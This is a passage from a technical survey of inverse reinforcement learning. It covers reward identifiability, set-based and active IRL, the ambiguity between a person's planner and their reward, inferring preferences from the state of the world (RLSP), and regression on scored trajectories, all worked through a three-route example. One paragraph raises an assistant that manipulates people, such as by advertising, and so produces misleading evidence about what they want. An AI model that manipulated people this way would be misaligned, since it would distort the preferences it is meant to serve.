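This gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same wrong reward in both.

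If the traveller chooses among whole routes with α = 1, the true weights (−1, −5, 10) and the alternative weights (−2, −6, 0) predict identical choices at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the true weights predict route A 31 per cent of the time and the alternative predicts it 77 per cent of the time. The undetectable change in the weights is (1, 1, 10) at γ = 0.9 but (1, 1, 2) at γ = 0.5, so only the true weights fit both sets of choices. No constant is left undetermined, because the reward after the goal is known to be zero.

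The two discount factors must be well apart in practice. If the second is 0.89, the true weights predict A for 61 per cent of trips along A or B, and the alternative weights predict it for 65 per cent. Telling them apart would take several hundred trips. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations may have a unique solution and still magnify small errors in the estimated policies.

A second environment also has to differ in a way that distinguishes the candidate weights. A new map with other stretches of road and mud would not help if every route still ended at the goal, because (1, 1, 10) would still add 10 to each. Adding an option to stay at home, with a return of 0, would help. The traveller would set off for a return of 4.58 under the true weights, but would usually stay at home under (−2, −6, 0), where the best route returns −5.42.

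### Tasks with a deadline

One environment can be enough if the task always stops after a fixed number of steps. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for deterministic environments. Shaping leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) in the return, where s_T is the final state and Φ is the potential. A demonstrator who could finish in any state would favour those with a high potential, so the observer would be able to tell the shaped reward from the original.

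In such a world, a noisily rational demonstrator always reveals the returns of whole trajectories up to a constant, because the log probabilities of any two trajectories differ by exactly as much as their returns. Finding the reward for each state and action then means solving a system of linear equations. Each trajectory gives one equation, whose coefficients are the number of times it visits each state and action. The system has a single solution only if there are enough different trajectories.

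Kim and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from any state to any other, a long enough deadline provides this variety exactly when the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor above 1. For example, a counter on a chessboard that must move to a neighbouring square each turn, alternating between black and white, can only make loops of even length. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 1 on black squares changes the total reward by the same amount for all runs of a given length from the same start. If the counter may also stay where it is, runs of the same length can contain different numbers of white squares, and the observer can detect the change.

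Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze should design the maze so that the mouse can stand still. Chance events make the problem harder. If the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, its behaviour carries no information about which states it prefers. Cao and colleagues extend the result to partly random worlds in which the agent's actions can sufficiently vary its expected time in each state.

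### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity about the reward as harmless if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same answer to the question at hand. For example, the demonstrator's choices are usually enough to determine which policy is optimal in the demonstrator's own environment.

This assumes that the learner can carry out the optimal policy. One set of weights from the linear programme, 1 for road and −1 for mud and the goal, correctly ranks route A first but ranks C above B. If A is closed, a learner with these weights takes C, which has a true return of 2.6, instead of B, which has a true return of 4.0.

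A change in the dynamics is a bigger problem. Suppose an observer stores the shaped rewards from the earlier table as fixed values for each place, with 8 for the last stretch of road on route A. A landslide then blocks the way from there to the goal. Route A now has a true return of −2.71, but the stored rewards still give it 4.58, so the learner walks to the dead end when the true weights would have led it to take route B.

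Skalse and colleagues prove that much smaller changes can also be enough. For example, a ferry might land at the north pier half the time and at the south pier otherwise. Behaviour reveals only the average reward for taking the ferry, so rewards of x for the north pier and −x for the south fit just as well as zero for both. If the ferry starts landing at the north pier 60 per cent of the time, the average becomes 0.2x, where x could be any number. The proof needs rewards that depend on where an action leads. Letting the reward depend only on the current state and action removes this problem but not the one in the landslide example.

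Cao and colleagues connect all this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that past behaviour alone is a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people change how they decide when policy changes. The Danish car study that Rawat and Rust describe concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut emissions and make most citizens better off. The claim that most citizens would be better off is about the reward itself, so it cannot safely be based on just any reward that reproduces past purchases.

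### Keeping the whole set of rewards

Instead of choosing one reward early, an observer can describe all those that fit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. For each one, the observer states the largest amount ε by which that demonstrator might fall short of the best possible return. A reward stays in the set if it satisfies

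(best return under R) − (demonstrator's return under R) ≤ ε

for every demonstrator. These conditions are linear, so standard software can handle them.

Suppose the road and goal weights are known. If one traveller loses at most 0.5 by taking route A, the mud weight is at most −3.92. If another loses at most 1 by taking route B, the mud weight is at least −5.42. The true value of −5 lies between these limits, which the observer found without modelling how either traveller makes mistakes.

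Additional demonstrators can only shrink the set. For example, the earlier demonstrators are all optimal under a reward function that gives equal reward for everything they did and none for anything else. A new demonstrator who spends a fifth of the time on other things loses a fifth of the available reward, so this reward function is ruled out if the ε stated for that demonstrator is smaller than that loss.

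If some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the stated losses are small, the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. Kim and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators' limits together exclude each seriously wrong reward. They construct cases in which the error of the set-based method becomes arbitrarily small, while maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking demonstrators keep a fixed error. Their method also did better than the alternatives in experiments on grids and in fine-tuning language models.

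The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the choice of ε. In the example, route B loses the traveller 0.58 under the true reward. An observer who set the limit at 0.5 would conclude that the mud weight is at least −4.92, which excludes the true weight. A very large limit would exclude almost nothing.

The observer may still need one reward to act on. According to Kim and colleagues, Lazzati and Metelli have derived formulas for the centre of the set. In the two-traveller example, the centre is a mud weight of −4.67, for which A is the best route. If all rewards in the set are equally likely, the centre is their average, so the best policy for the centre has the smallest expected loss, as in Bayesian IRL. But the centre depends on the set's bounds. If the only evidence is an optimal traveller on route A, the mud weight is at most −4.42. The centre is then −7.2 if the observer limits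 weights to −10 or above, and −12.2 if the limit is −20.

### Choosing environments so that the reward transfers

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environments to watch the demonstrator in. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change and the demonstrator's time is expensive. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily alter an object's friction or weight, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

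An environment is informative about a change in the weights if that change would alter the demonstrator's behaviour there. When there are no chance events, the information is the matrix α Cov(μ), where the covariance is over the demonstrator's runs. For the three routes, the information about the change (1, 1, 10) is zero because that change affects all three equally, so repeating the trip will never provide any.

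The algorithm first goes through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is least certain. For the traveller, a good choice would be a goal six or seven steps away by road, with the option of staying at home. The return is 0.63 for six steps and −0.43 for seven, so the decision to go or stay is close, and the traveller's choices would show how much arriving is worth.

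After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the right features and α are known. If the demonstrator doesn't behave as the model assumes, the guarantee includes an extra error that more rounds don't remove.

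### Separating values from irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the earlier assumption that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. It describes a person as a reward R and a planner p, which converts a reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy exactly and wants to recover both R and p.

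Without further assumptions, a person's behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner ignores the reward and still produces the observed policy. An assistant that tries to help the person can't rule out a serious mistake, because whatever policy it follows, under some reward it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that it doesn't help. Any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to generate it. Several absurd pairs contain hardly anything more:

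- a planner that always follows the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that looks only at the next reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

In addition, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any explanation gives another explanation that is about as simple. A rational traveller with weights (−1, −5, 10) takes route A, and so does a perverse traveller with weights (1, 5, −10) who always picks the worst route by those weights. Both switch to B if the mud dries out, and they make the same choice in every other landscape. Extra environments therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, although they help with shaping. An assistant that relied on the perverse explanation would direct the traveller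 to route C.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

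One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and a language could have a one-character name for the true pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but such a language would already contain the answer. Their result applies to languages in which basic operations such as negation are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

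They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some. Even quite weak assumptions rule out many explanations. If we assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the perverse traveller. If we also assume that their choices respond to their reward and that they plan ahead, we can rule out the absurd pairs in the list. It is much harder to decide whether a traveller who takes route B is impatient, is misinformed or doesn't mind mud.

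Other evidence can help identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence. They would still need to know which parts of her brain represent each of these. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, if we assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

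*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve the model of the demonstrator: adding known biases by hand, or learning the model from data. Learning it is difficult, and researchers who tried it with demonstrations from several similar tasks concluded that the observer needed prior knowledge of the bias. Chan and colleagues found that when the observer does know the kind of irrationality, an irrational demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one.

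An assistant that influences people can also create the evidence it learns from. If a manipulative advertisement gets someone to buy a product, a naive observer will infer that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann treat manipulation as putting a person in a situation where they pursue their own reward poorly. An assistant can detect manipulation only if it has already separated the person's reward from their planner.

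### How far a small modelling error can distort the reward

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π̃(a)), which is zero when the person's real policy π and the model's policy π̃ agree.

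The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but for whom the inferred weights are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest that the allowed weights permit. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data set. A driver would have to be especially likely to turn the wheel by precisely the recorded angles and not by very slightly different ones, which Hong and colleagues reasonably consider unlikely in practice.

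The encouraging result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the weights, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount c in every direction. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence, so this limit falls in proportion to the divergence as the model improves. Many simple biases meet the condition, but Hong and colleagues give a navigation example that violates it.

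The three routes show how much c matters. Suppose the traveller chooses noisily with α = 1 but, one day in ten, follows a friend who always takes B. The observer doesn't know about the friend and estimates the mud weight from a very large number of trips.

| True mud weight | KL divergence | Inferred mud weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | −4.75 |
| −10 | 0.25 | −6.8 |

The same habit causes a much larger error for the traveller who hates mud. Under the model, this person would almost never take B, so even a few such trips shift the estimate a long way. The likelihood also changes very little between weights of −8 and −10, so it does little to limit the shift.

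Hong and colleagues tested several simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, and then used demonstrations from real people. Where the concavity condition was likely to hold, small modelling errors didn't cause large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate found that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference, but they allow arbitrary potential shaping, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a unique reward if the model were correct.

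### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most models of mistakes assume that the demonstrator's habits stay the same. But someone who has just joined a streaming service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of their taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer while the demonstrator is still finding out what works.

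Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss per step, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. Predicting the best action is then easy. If an observer always guesses the learner's previous action, the observer's total loss is at most the learner's plus one, for the first guess. Inferring the sizes of the rewards is impossible in general. A traveller who tries each route a few times and then always takes A might behave this way whether the mud weight is −5 or −50. The researchers prove that, for any prediction method, there is a learner for which the total error grows in proportion to time.

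An observer can learn more from someone who keeps choosing noisily, with a known α, while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer only needs to count how often the person takes each action and use logarithms to convert the frequencies into rewards. Suppose the traveller believes for the first 100 trips that the mud weight is −2 and then learns that it is −5. After 1,000 trips, the expected frequencies imply that route A is worth 0.36 more than B. After 10,000 trips, they imply 0.56, close to the true 0.58, because the first 100 trips are then a small share of the total.

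This works when the observer knows the sum of the rewards beforehand, since the observer can infer only the differences between rewards from frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer could also learn to predict the noisy learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows only with the square root of time.

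## Inferring a reward from the final state alone

An observer with no record of anyone's choices may still learn what people want from the state of the place where they live. The main example in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) is a room with a vase standing where people walk. Alice, who lives there, asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase, which is on the shortest path. The robot can infer that Alice would have broken the vase if she wanted it broken, and would probably have knocked it over by now if she didn't care. The vase is intact, so she has probably been walking around it. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence of what she wants, because it would settle under almost any reward.

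Suppose a careless person has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the vase each time they cross the room, and a careful person has a 1 per cent chance. After 20 crossings, the vase survives with probability 0.12 if the person is careless and 0.82 if they are careful, so an intact vase multiplies the odds that Alice is careful by about 7. After 50 crossings, it multiplies them by about 117. Dust is equally likely in both cases, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

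### The likelihood of a final state

Let the robot arrive at time 0, and let Alice have been acting since time −T. The probability of the observed state s₀ is the total probability of every past that ends in it:

p(s₀ | w) = Σ_τ p(τ | w), summed over all τ that end in s₀

The probability of each past is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, Alice's actions and the resulting transitions. Shah and colleagues compute the action probabilities with the soft Bellman equations of causal entropy IRL, using a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

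To find the weights that make s₀ most likely, we need the gradient of log p(s₀ | w). Since ∇p(τ | w) = p(τ | w) ∇log p(τ | w), this is

∇log p(s₀ | w) = Σ_τ p(τ | s₀, w) ∇log p(τ | w)

The last factor is the ordinary IRL gradient for an observer who saw all of τ. The gradient for a final state is therefore the average of these gradients over all possible pasts, weighted by each past's probability given s₀ and the current weights.

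In the three-route example, suppose the current weights are the true ones and the traveller chooses among whole routes with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The gradient then depends on what the observer can see at the goal.

| Observation at the goal | Probabilities of A, B, C | Gradient for road, mud, goal |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller has arrived | 0.59, 0.33, 0.08 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Clean boots | 1, 0, 0 | 1.03, −0.40, −0.06 |
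| Dirty boots | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | −1.48, 0.58, 0.09 |

As before, the observer learns nothing from knowing only that the traveller arrived. Seeing clean boots tells the observer as much as seeing the full trajectory. If the boots are dirty, the traveller could have taken either of two routes, but both suggest that the traveller minds mud less than the current weights imply.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

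Even a small room has too many possible pasts to list. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses dynamic programming to add them up. The gradient for a single past is a sum over its steps of

g(sₜ, aₜ) = φ(sₜ) + E[Fₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)] − Fₜ(sₜ)

where Fₜ(s) is the total of each feature that Alice can expect to collect from state s at time t until time 0. Each term therefore measures how choosing the action changed what she could expect. It averages over the next states that might have followed, so a lucky result doesn't count as something she chose. The usual gradient, observed minus expected feature sums, relies on many demonstrations to average out luck, but here the observer has only one state.

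Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Work backwards from time 0 to find Alice's policy and the values of F for the current weights.
2. Work forwards from time −T to find pₜ(s), the probability of being in state s at time t, along with a running total Gₜ(s) of the gradients of all pasts that reach s, each multiplied by its probability.
3. Divide G₀(s₀) by p₀(s₀) to get the gradient, add the gradient of the log prior, and adjust the weights.

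The running total starts at zero and follows the rule

Gₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) πₜ(a | s) [ pₜ(s) g(s, a) + Gₜ(s) ]

Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the full posterior, as in Bayesian IRL, but this was slower and noisier.

### Tests in small grid worlds

The inferred reward is likely to be highest in the state the robot finds, so a robot that followed it alone would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a stated reward that left something out, and added the inferred reward to it:

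w_final = w_Alice + λ w_stated

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared RLSP with three alternatives. One robot followed only the stated reward, and another was also penalised for any change in the features. The third used relative reachability, which penalises actions that make other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. For the first comparison, RLSP was given Alice's starting state.

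| Test | Stated reward alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward stated | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, part of reward stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
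| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most of Alice's likely paths crossed one. In the second test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP learned to avoid breaking the train and put no weight on its position, which changed regardless of what Alice did. The robot with a penalty for change immediately broke the train to stop it moving.

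The apple test had no stated reward. Alice's basket was empty at the start and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that she liked having apples in the basket, and the robot picked more.

In the battery test, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and in the final state she had one left and the train was running. RLSP inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference explained the state almost equally well. The robot used the remaining battery correctly, but if batteries had had a different use, the same reward weights could have led it to waste them.

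RLSP failed the last test because it lacked evidence about the vase. The vase was far from any sensible path to Alice's goal, so she would hardly ever have broken it, whether or not she cared about it. RLSP therefore gave the vase a weight near zero, and the robot walked through it on the way to a different goal. The penalty methods avoided the vase because they don't depend on what Alice might have done.

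### Uncertainty about when and where the past began

A real robot would seldom know where Alice started. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting state with a uniform distribution over all states, the robot still succeeded in the other tests and also avoided the distant vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest path from there would have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase became evidence that she cared about keeping it intact. The spurious preference for carpets also disappeared. But some correct inferences became weaker. For instance, the basket might already have held apples at the start, in which case Alice had picked fewer.

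The robot also has to assume a value for T, the length of Alice's past activity. If T is too short, the robot learns little, because almost any reward could explain one or two actions. If T is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimates positive goals, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. In the battery test, a T of 100 would mean that Alice had waited until step 98 to replace the battery, which no reward explains well.

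Shah and colleagues report that with a wrong T, performance fell gradually to about what the stated reward achieved alone. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP highly sensitive to T. Both can be true, since a robot can fall back on its stated reward even when the inferred one is poor.

Chandra and colleagues avoid choosing T by considering pasts of every length. They also let the observer see the agent partway through its task. To infer which of several goals the agent is pursuing, their method traces paths backwards from the observed state, much as graphics software traces light backwards from a camera. With 10 samples per goal, it produced estimates comparable to those of an earlier method that needed more than 300,000. The estimates correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people. This supports the method as a model of how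 people interpret a snapshot, but it doesn't show that the inferred goals are correct, because people can misread snapshots.

### Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP has to consider every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint positions and speeds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, sample possible pasts instead. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one model to guess which action led to a state and another to guess the state before that action. Alternating between them produces a simulated past that ends in s₀. The estimated gradient is then

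(average feature sums of the backward runs) − (average feature sums of forward runs from the same starting points)

Suppose the current weights favour breaking the vase. The forward runs break it, but the backward runs can't, because they must end with it intact. This difference between the runs lowers the weight on broken vases.

Deep RLSP also learns its features. A neural network learns to represent each state by 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the original, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Lindner and colleagues didn't let the algorithm learn an arbitrary reward from s₀, because the simplest one would reward only that state.

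They tested the method on simulated robots: a pole to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" to run forwards or backwards, and a one-legged hopper. They first trained agents on the true rewards, then gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 states from those agents' runs. One comparison method, AverageFeatures, rewarded similarity to the average observed state. Another, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also received the agents' actions and the states that followed. The table gives average returns over three runs for 1, 10 and 50 observed states, in that order.

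| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1,000 | 303, 335, 339 | 6, 3, 6 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 |
| Cheetah forwards | 13,236 | 4,591, 6,917, 6,078 | 6,466, 6,245, 4,504 | −288, −296, −54 |
| Cheetah backwards | 13,361 | 5,730, 7,917, 7,588 | 12,443, 12,829, 11,616 | −335, −283, 2,113 |
| Hopper, run ends after a fall | 3,274 | 68, 47, 72 | 99, 159, 65 | 991, 813, 501 |
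| Hopper, falls penalised | 3,363 | 1,850, 2,998, 1,667 | 2,537, 3,103, 2,078 | 990, 784, 508 |

Deep RLSP learned to run from very little evidence, but simulating the past helped less than these returns suggest. AverageFeatures, which simulates nothing, did better than Deep RLSP in 9 of the 15 comparisons. A single state from a running cheetah already shows its direction and speed, because a state includes the speeds of the joints as well as their positions.

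On the pole task, the spread of the results suggests that only one of the three runs succeeded. The training data for this task also had to include expert runs, because a pole under random control falls before the models can learn what balancing looks like. The hopper learned to jump but often fell. GAIL's hopper stood still or fell slowly, which earned more when a fall ended the run.

Simulation was more useful for complicated behaviour. Lindner and colleagues tested two skills that another algorithm had discovered, balancing on the front leg and making long jumps. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. It needed 50 states to reproduce the jumps reasonably closely. AverageFeatures learned neither skill. The researchers judged these results by watching videos because their numerical similarity measure was inconclusive.

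When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies more thoroughly on the inferred rewards for these two skills, the cheetah jumped erratically or did forward flips. The rewards had worked earlier partly because the original training had not optimised them very far. Simulating 30 steps into the past gave worse results than simulating 10, probably because errors in the backward models accumulated.

### What the observer must know about the past

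The inference about the vase depends on knowing that vases break easily and stay broken. A robot that didn't know dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice put the dust there deliberately. RLSP takes the transition probabilities as given, and Deep RLSP still needs a simulator that it can run forwards. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting rewards and policies didn't work in the actual environment.

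RLSP also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan, so if the robot arrives while she is repainting the hall, it may infer that she likes dust sheets on the furniture. A state can also reflect what people had time for, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The state of a shared house is a compromise among several people, but both algorithms assume a single agent.

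People also value conditions they didn't create, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would not infer that we want oxygen there, because human action didn't put it there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, include such conditions when they use the present state to measure how much harm an AI agent could do. They compare the expected return if nobody deploys the agent with the expected return of a simple trajectory unrelated to human preferences. Performance is η-catastrophic if its expected return is below the first value by at least a fraction η of the difference. In their grid example, the two values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent with an expected return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the favourable starting state, and the rest comes from improvements that people later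 make.

### Combining the state with a stated task

The inferred reward favours leaving things as they are, which Shah calls a "status quo bias" in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. But Alice usually gives the robot a task because she wants something to change. If her room is messy and she asks the robot to clean it, the inferred reward conflicts with the reward for cleaning.

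Adding the rewards requires choosing λ, and there is no obvious way to choose it. When Lindner and colleagues repeated the grid tests, they gradually increased the influence of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they knew that the stated reward led to bad behaviour, which an ordinary user wouldn't know. Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior on the stated reward, with similar results. But such a prior assumes that Alice's past actions probably served the task she has just stated, when she may be asking the robot to do it because she hasn't.

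A more promising suggestion is to separate the task Alice was pursuing from the things she wanted to leave undisturbed. Data from several people might help, because their tasks differ but most of them want vases to stay intact. When the rewards conflict, the robot could also ask Alice. Shah's dissertation treats the inferred reward as a starting belief that the robot updates as it interacts with her.

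*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and observed states all as noisily rational choices, so that they can be combined as evidence about the reward. For an observed state, the options are the states the person could have brought about, and each is worth the unweighted average return of the pasts that lead to it. In the three-route example, clean boots are worth 4.58 and dirty boots 3.3, the average of B and C. The probability of clean boots is then 0.78, compared with 0.59 under Shah and colleagues' formula. Jeon and colleagues' simpler formula gives a higher probability because it ignores how many routes lead to dirty boots, and because it counts the unlikely route C as much as B. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same framework for six kinds of feedback, but observed states are not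 among them.

Recent work on household robots often learns directly from how people arrange objects, without simulating how the objects got there. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that use both current and earlier arrangements. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) tested several systems on how 72 people arranged items in cupboards, fridges and other storage spaces. A system that used only the current arrangement put 37 per cent of new objects where the person had put them, compared with 44 per cent for one that used a single earlier arrangement and 59 per cent for the best system, which used both kinds of evidence. The last two also relied on a large language model's general knowledge of where things belong, so the difference isn't entirely due to the extra arrangements. In crowded spaces, the first two systems made similar numbers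 of errors. Stray objects, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, easily misled the best system.

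## Estimating a reward from scored trajectories

Many people can judge a gymnastics routine they couldn't perform or a restaurant meal they couldn't cook. If a judge scores several complete runs, an observer who knows which states each run visited can estimate the judge's reward by linear regression. The performers don't have to be skilled, and the observer doesn't need to know what they were trying to do.

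The method comes from research on spoken dialogue systems, which talk with people to complete a task. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin used experts' scores for whole dialogues to assign rewards to the system's states. They developed the idea in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (2013). *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) and *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) later analysed the regression in detail and tested it.

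### Scores as noisy returns

The method assumes that the score for a trajectory τ is

v = w·μ(τ) + η

where w holds the judge's weights and η is an error that averages zero. The error may come from inconsistency or from rounding to a whole number. The observer can calculate μ(τ) from the record of the run, so only the weights are unknown. With n scored runs, the estimate is

ŵ = argmin_w Σᵢ (vᵢ − w·μ(τᵢ))²

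If M is the matrix whose rows are the runs' discounted feature sums, and v is the list of scores, the solution is ŵ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀv. This gives a reward ŵ·φ(s) for every state, including states that no run visited. The learner then solves one MDP to find the best policy for that reward, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves an MDP at every iteration.

The formula doesn't include the performer's transition probabilities, so the learner can estimate the reward without them. It needs transition probabilities only to plan its own route afterwards. Suppose a performer falls into the mud and can't get out. An observer who infers the reward from behaviour, and doesn't know that the performer is stuck, may conclude that the performer likes mud. If a judge who dislikes mud scores the run instead, the score is low and the regression lowers the weight on mud.

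The method assumes that the judge scores each trajectory by adding up its discounted rewards, that the observer knows the discount factor, and that the judge's errors cancel out on average. Real judges may not add up rewards this way, and their errors may not cancel out.

### Scoring the three routes

Suppose a judge shares the traveller's weights and scores each route exactly. The observer then has three equations:

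2.71 w_road + 0.729 w_goal = 4.58

w_mud + 0.9 w_goal = 4.0

w_road + 0.9 w_mud + 0.81 w_goal = 2.6

Route C is a stretch of road followed by all of route B, one step later. The road weight is therefore C's score minus 0.9 times B's score, or 2.6 − 3.6 = −1. The first equation then gives 10 for the goal, and the second gives −5 for the mud. These are the true weights, and the observer would have found them even if the traveller had picked the routes at random.

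If the judge rounds the scores to whole numbers, the answer changes:

| Scores for A, B and C | Road | Mud | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.58, 4.0, 2.6 | −1 | −5 | 10 |
| 5, 4, 3 | −0.60 | −4.18 | 9.09 |

Rounding changed the scores by at most 0.42, but it changed the mud weight by 0.82 and the goal weight by 0.91. In the worst case, with rounding errors of up to 0.5 on each score, the mud weight could be wrong by 3.3.

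The estimated weights still rank the three routes correctly, since they reproduce the scores of 5, 4 and 3. They also lead to the right decision if the mud dries out, when B is worth 7.6 and A only 5. They do worse on long walks. Under the estimated weights, walking eight steps along a road to a goal has a return of 0.50 and looks better than staying at home, but its true return is −1.39.

Scoring different routes improves the estimate, because some returns round up and others round down. Scoring the same routes again wouldn't help, because 4.58 rounds to 5 every time. Suppose the judge also scores four shorter routes, which reach the goal by one stretch of road, two stretches of road, mud then road, and two stretches of mud. Their returns of 8.0, 6.2, 2.2 and −1.4 round to 8, 6, 2 and −1. Regression on all seven scores gives weights of about (−0.81, −4.68, 9.63), which are closer to the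 true ones.

Extra runs also let the observer check the assumptions. Three weights can fit any three scores perfectly. For example, a judge who ignores delay gives the original routes 7, 5 and 4, and an observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can still match these scores with weights of (−0.5, −5.3, 11.5). With more runs than weights, a wrong assumption can show up as a bad fit.

### What scores reveal that choices leave open

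The regression has a single solution only if the observer has at least as many linearly independent runs as features. Runs are linearly independent if no run's feature sums are a weighted sum of the others'. If the judge scores only routes A and B, the observer can add any multiple of (−0.27, −0.9, 1) to the weights without changing the predicted score of either route. Scoring A and B again may reduce the noise but can't resolve this ambiguity.

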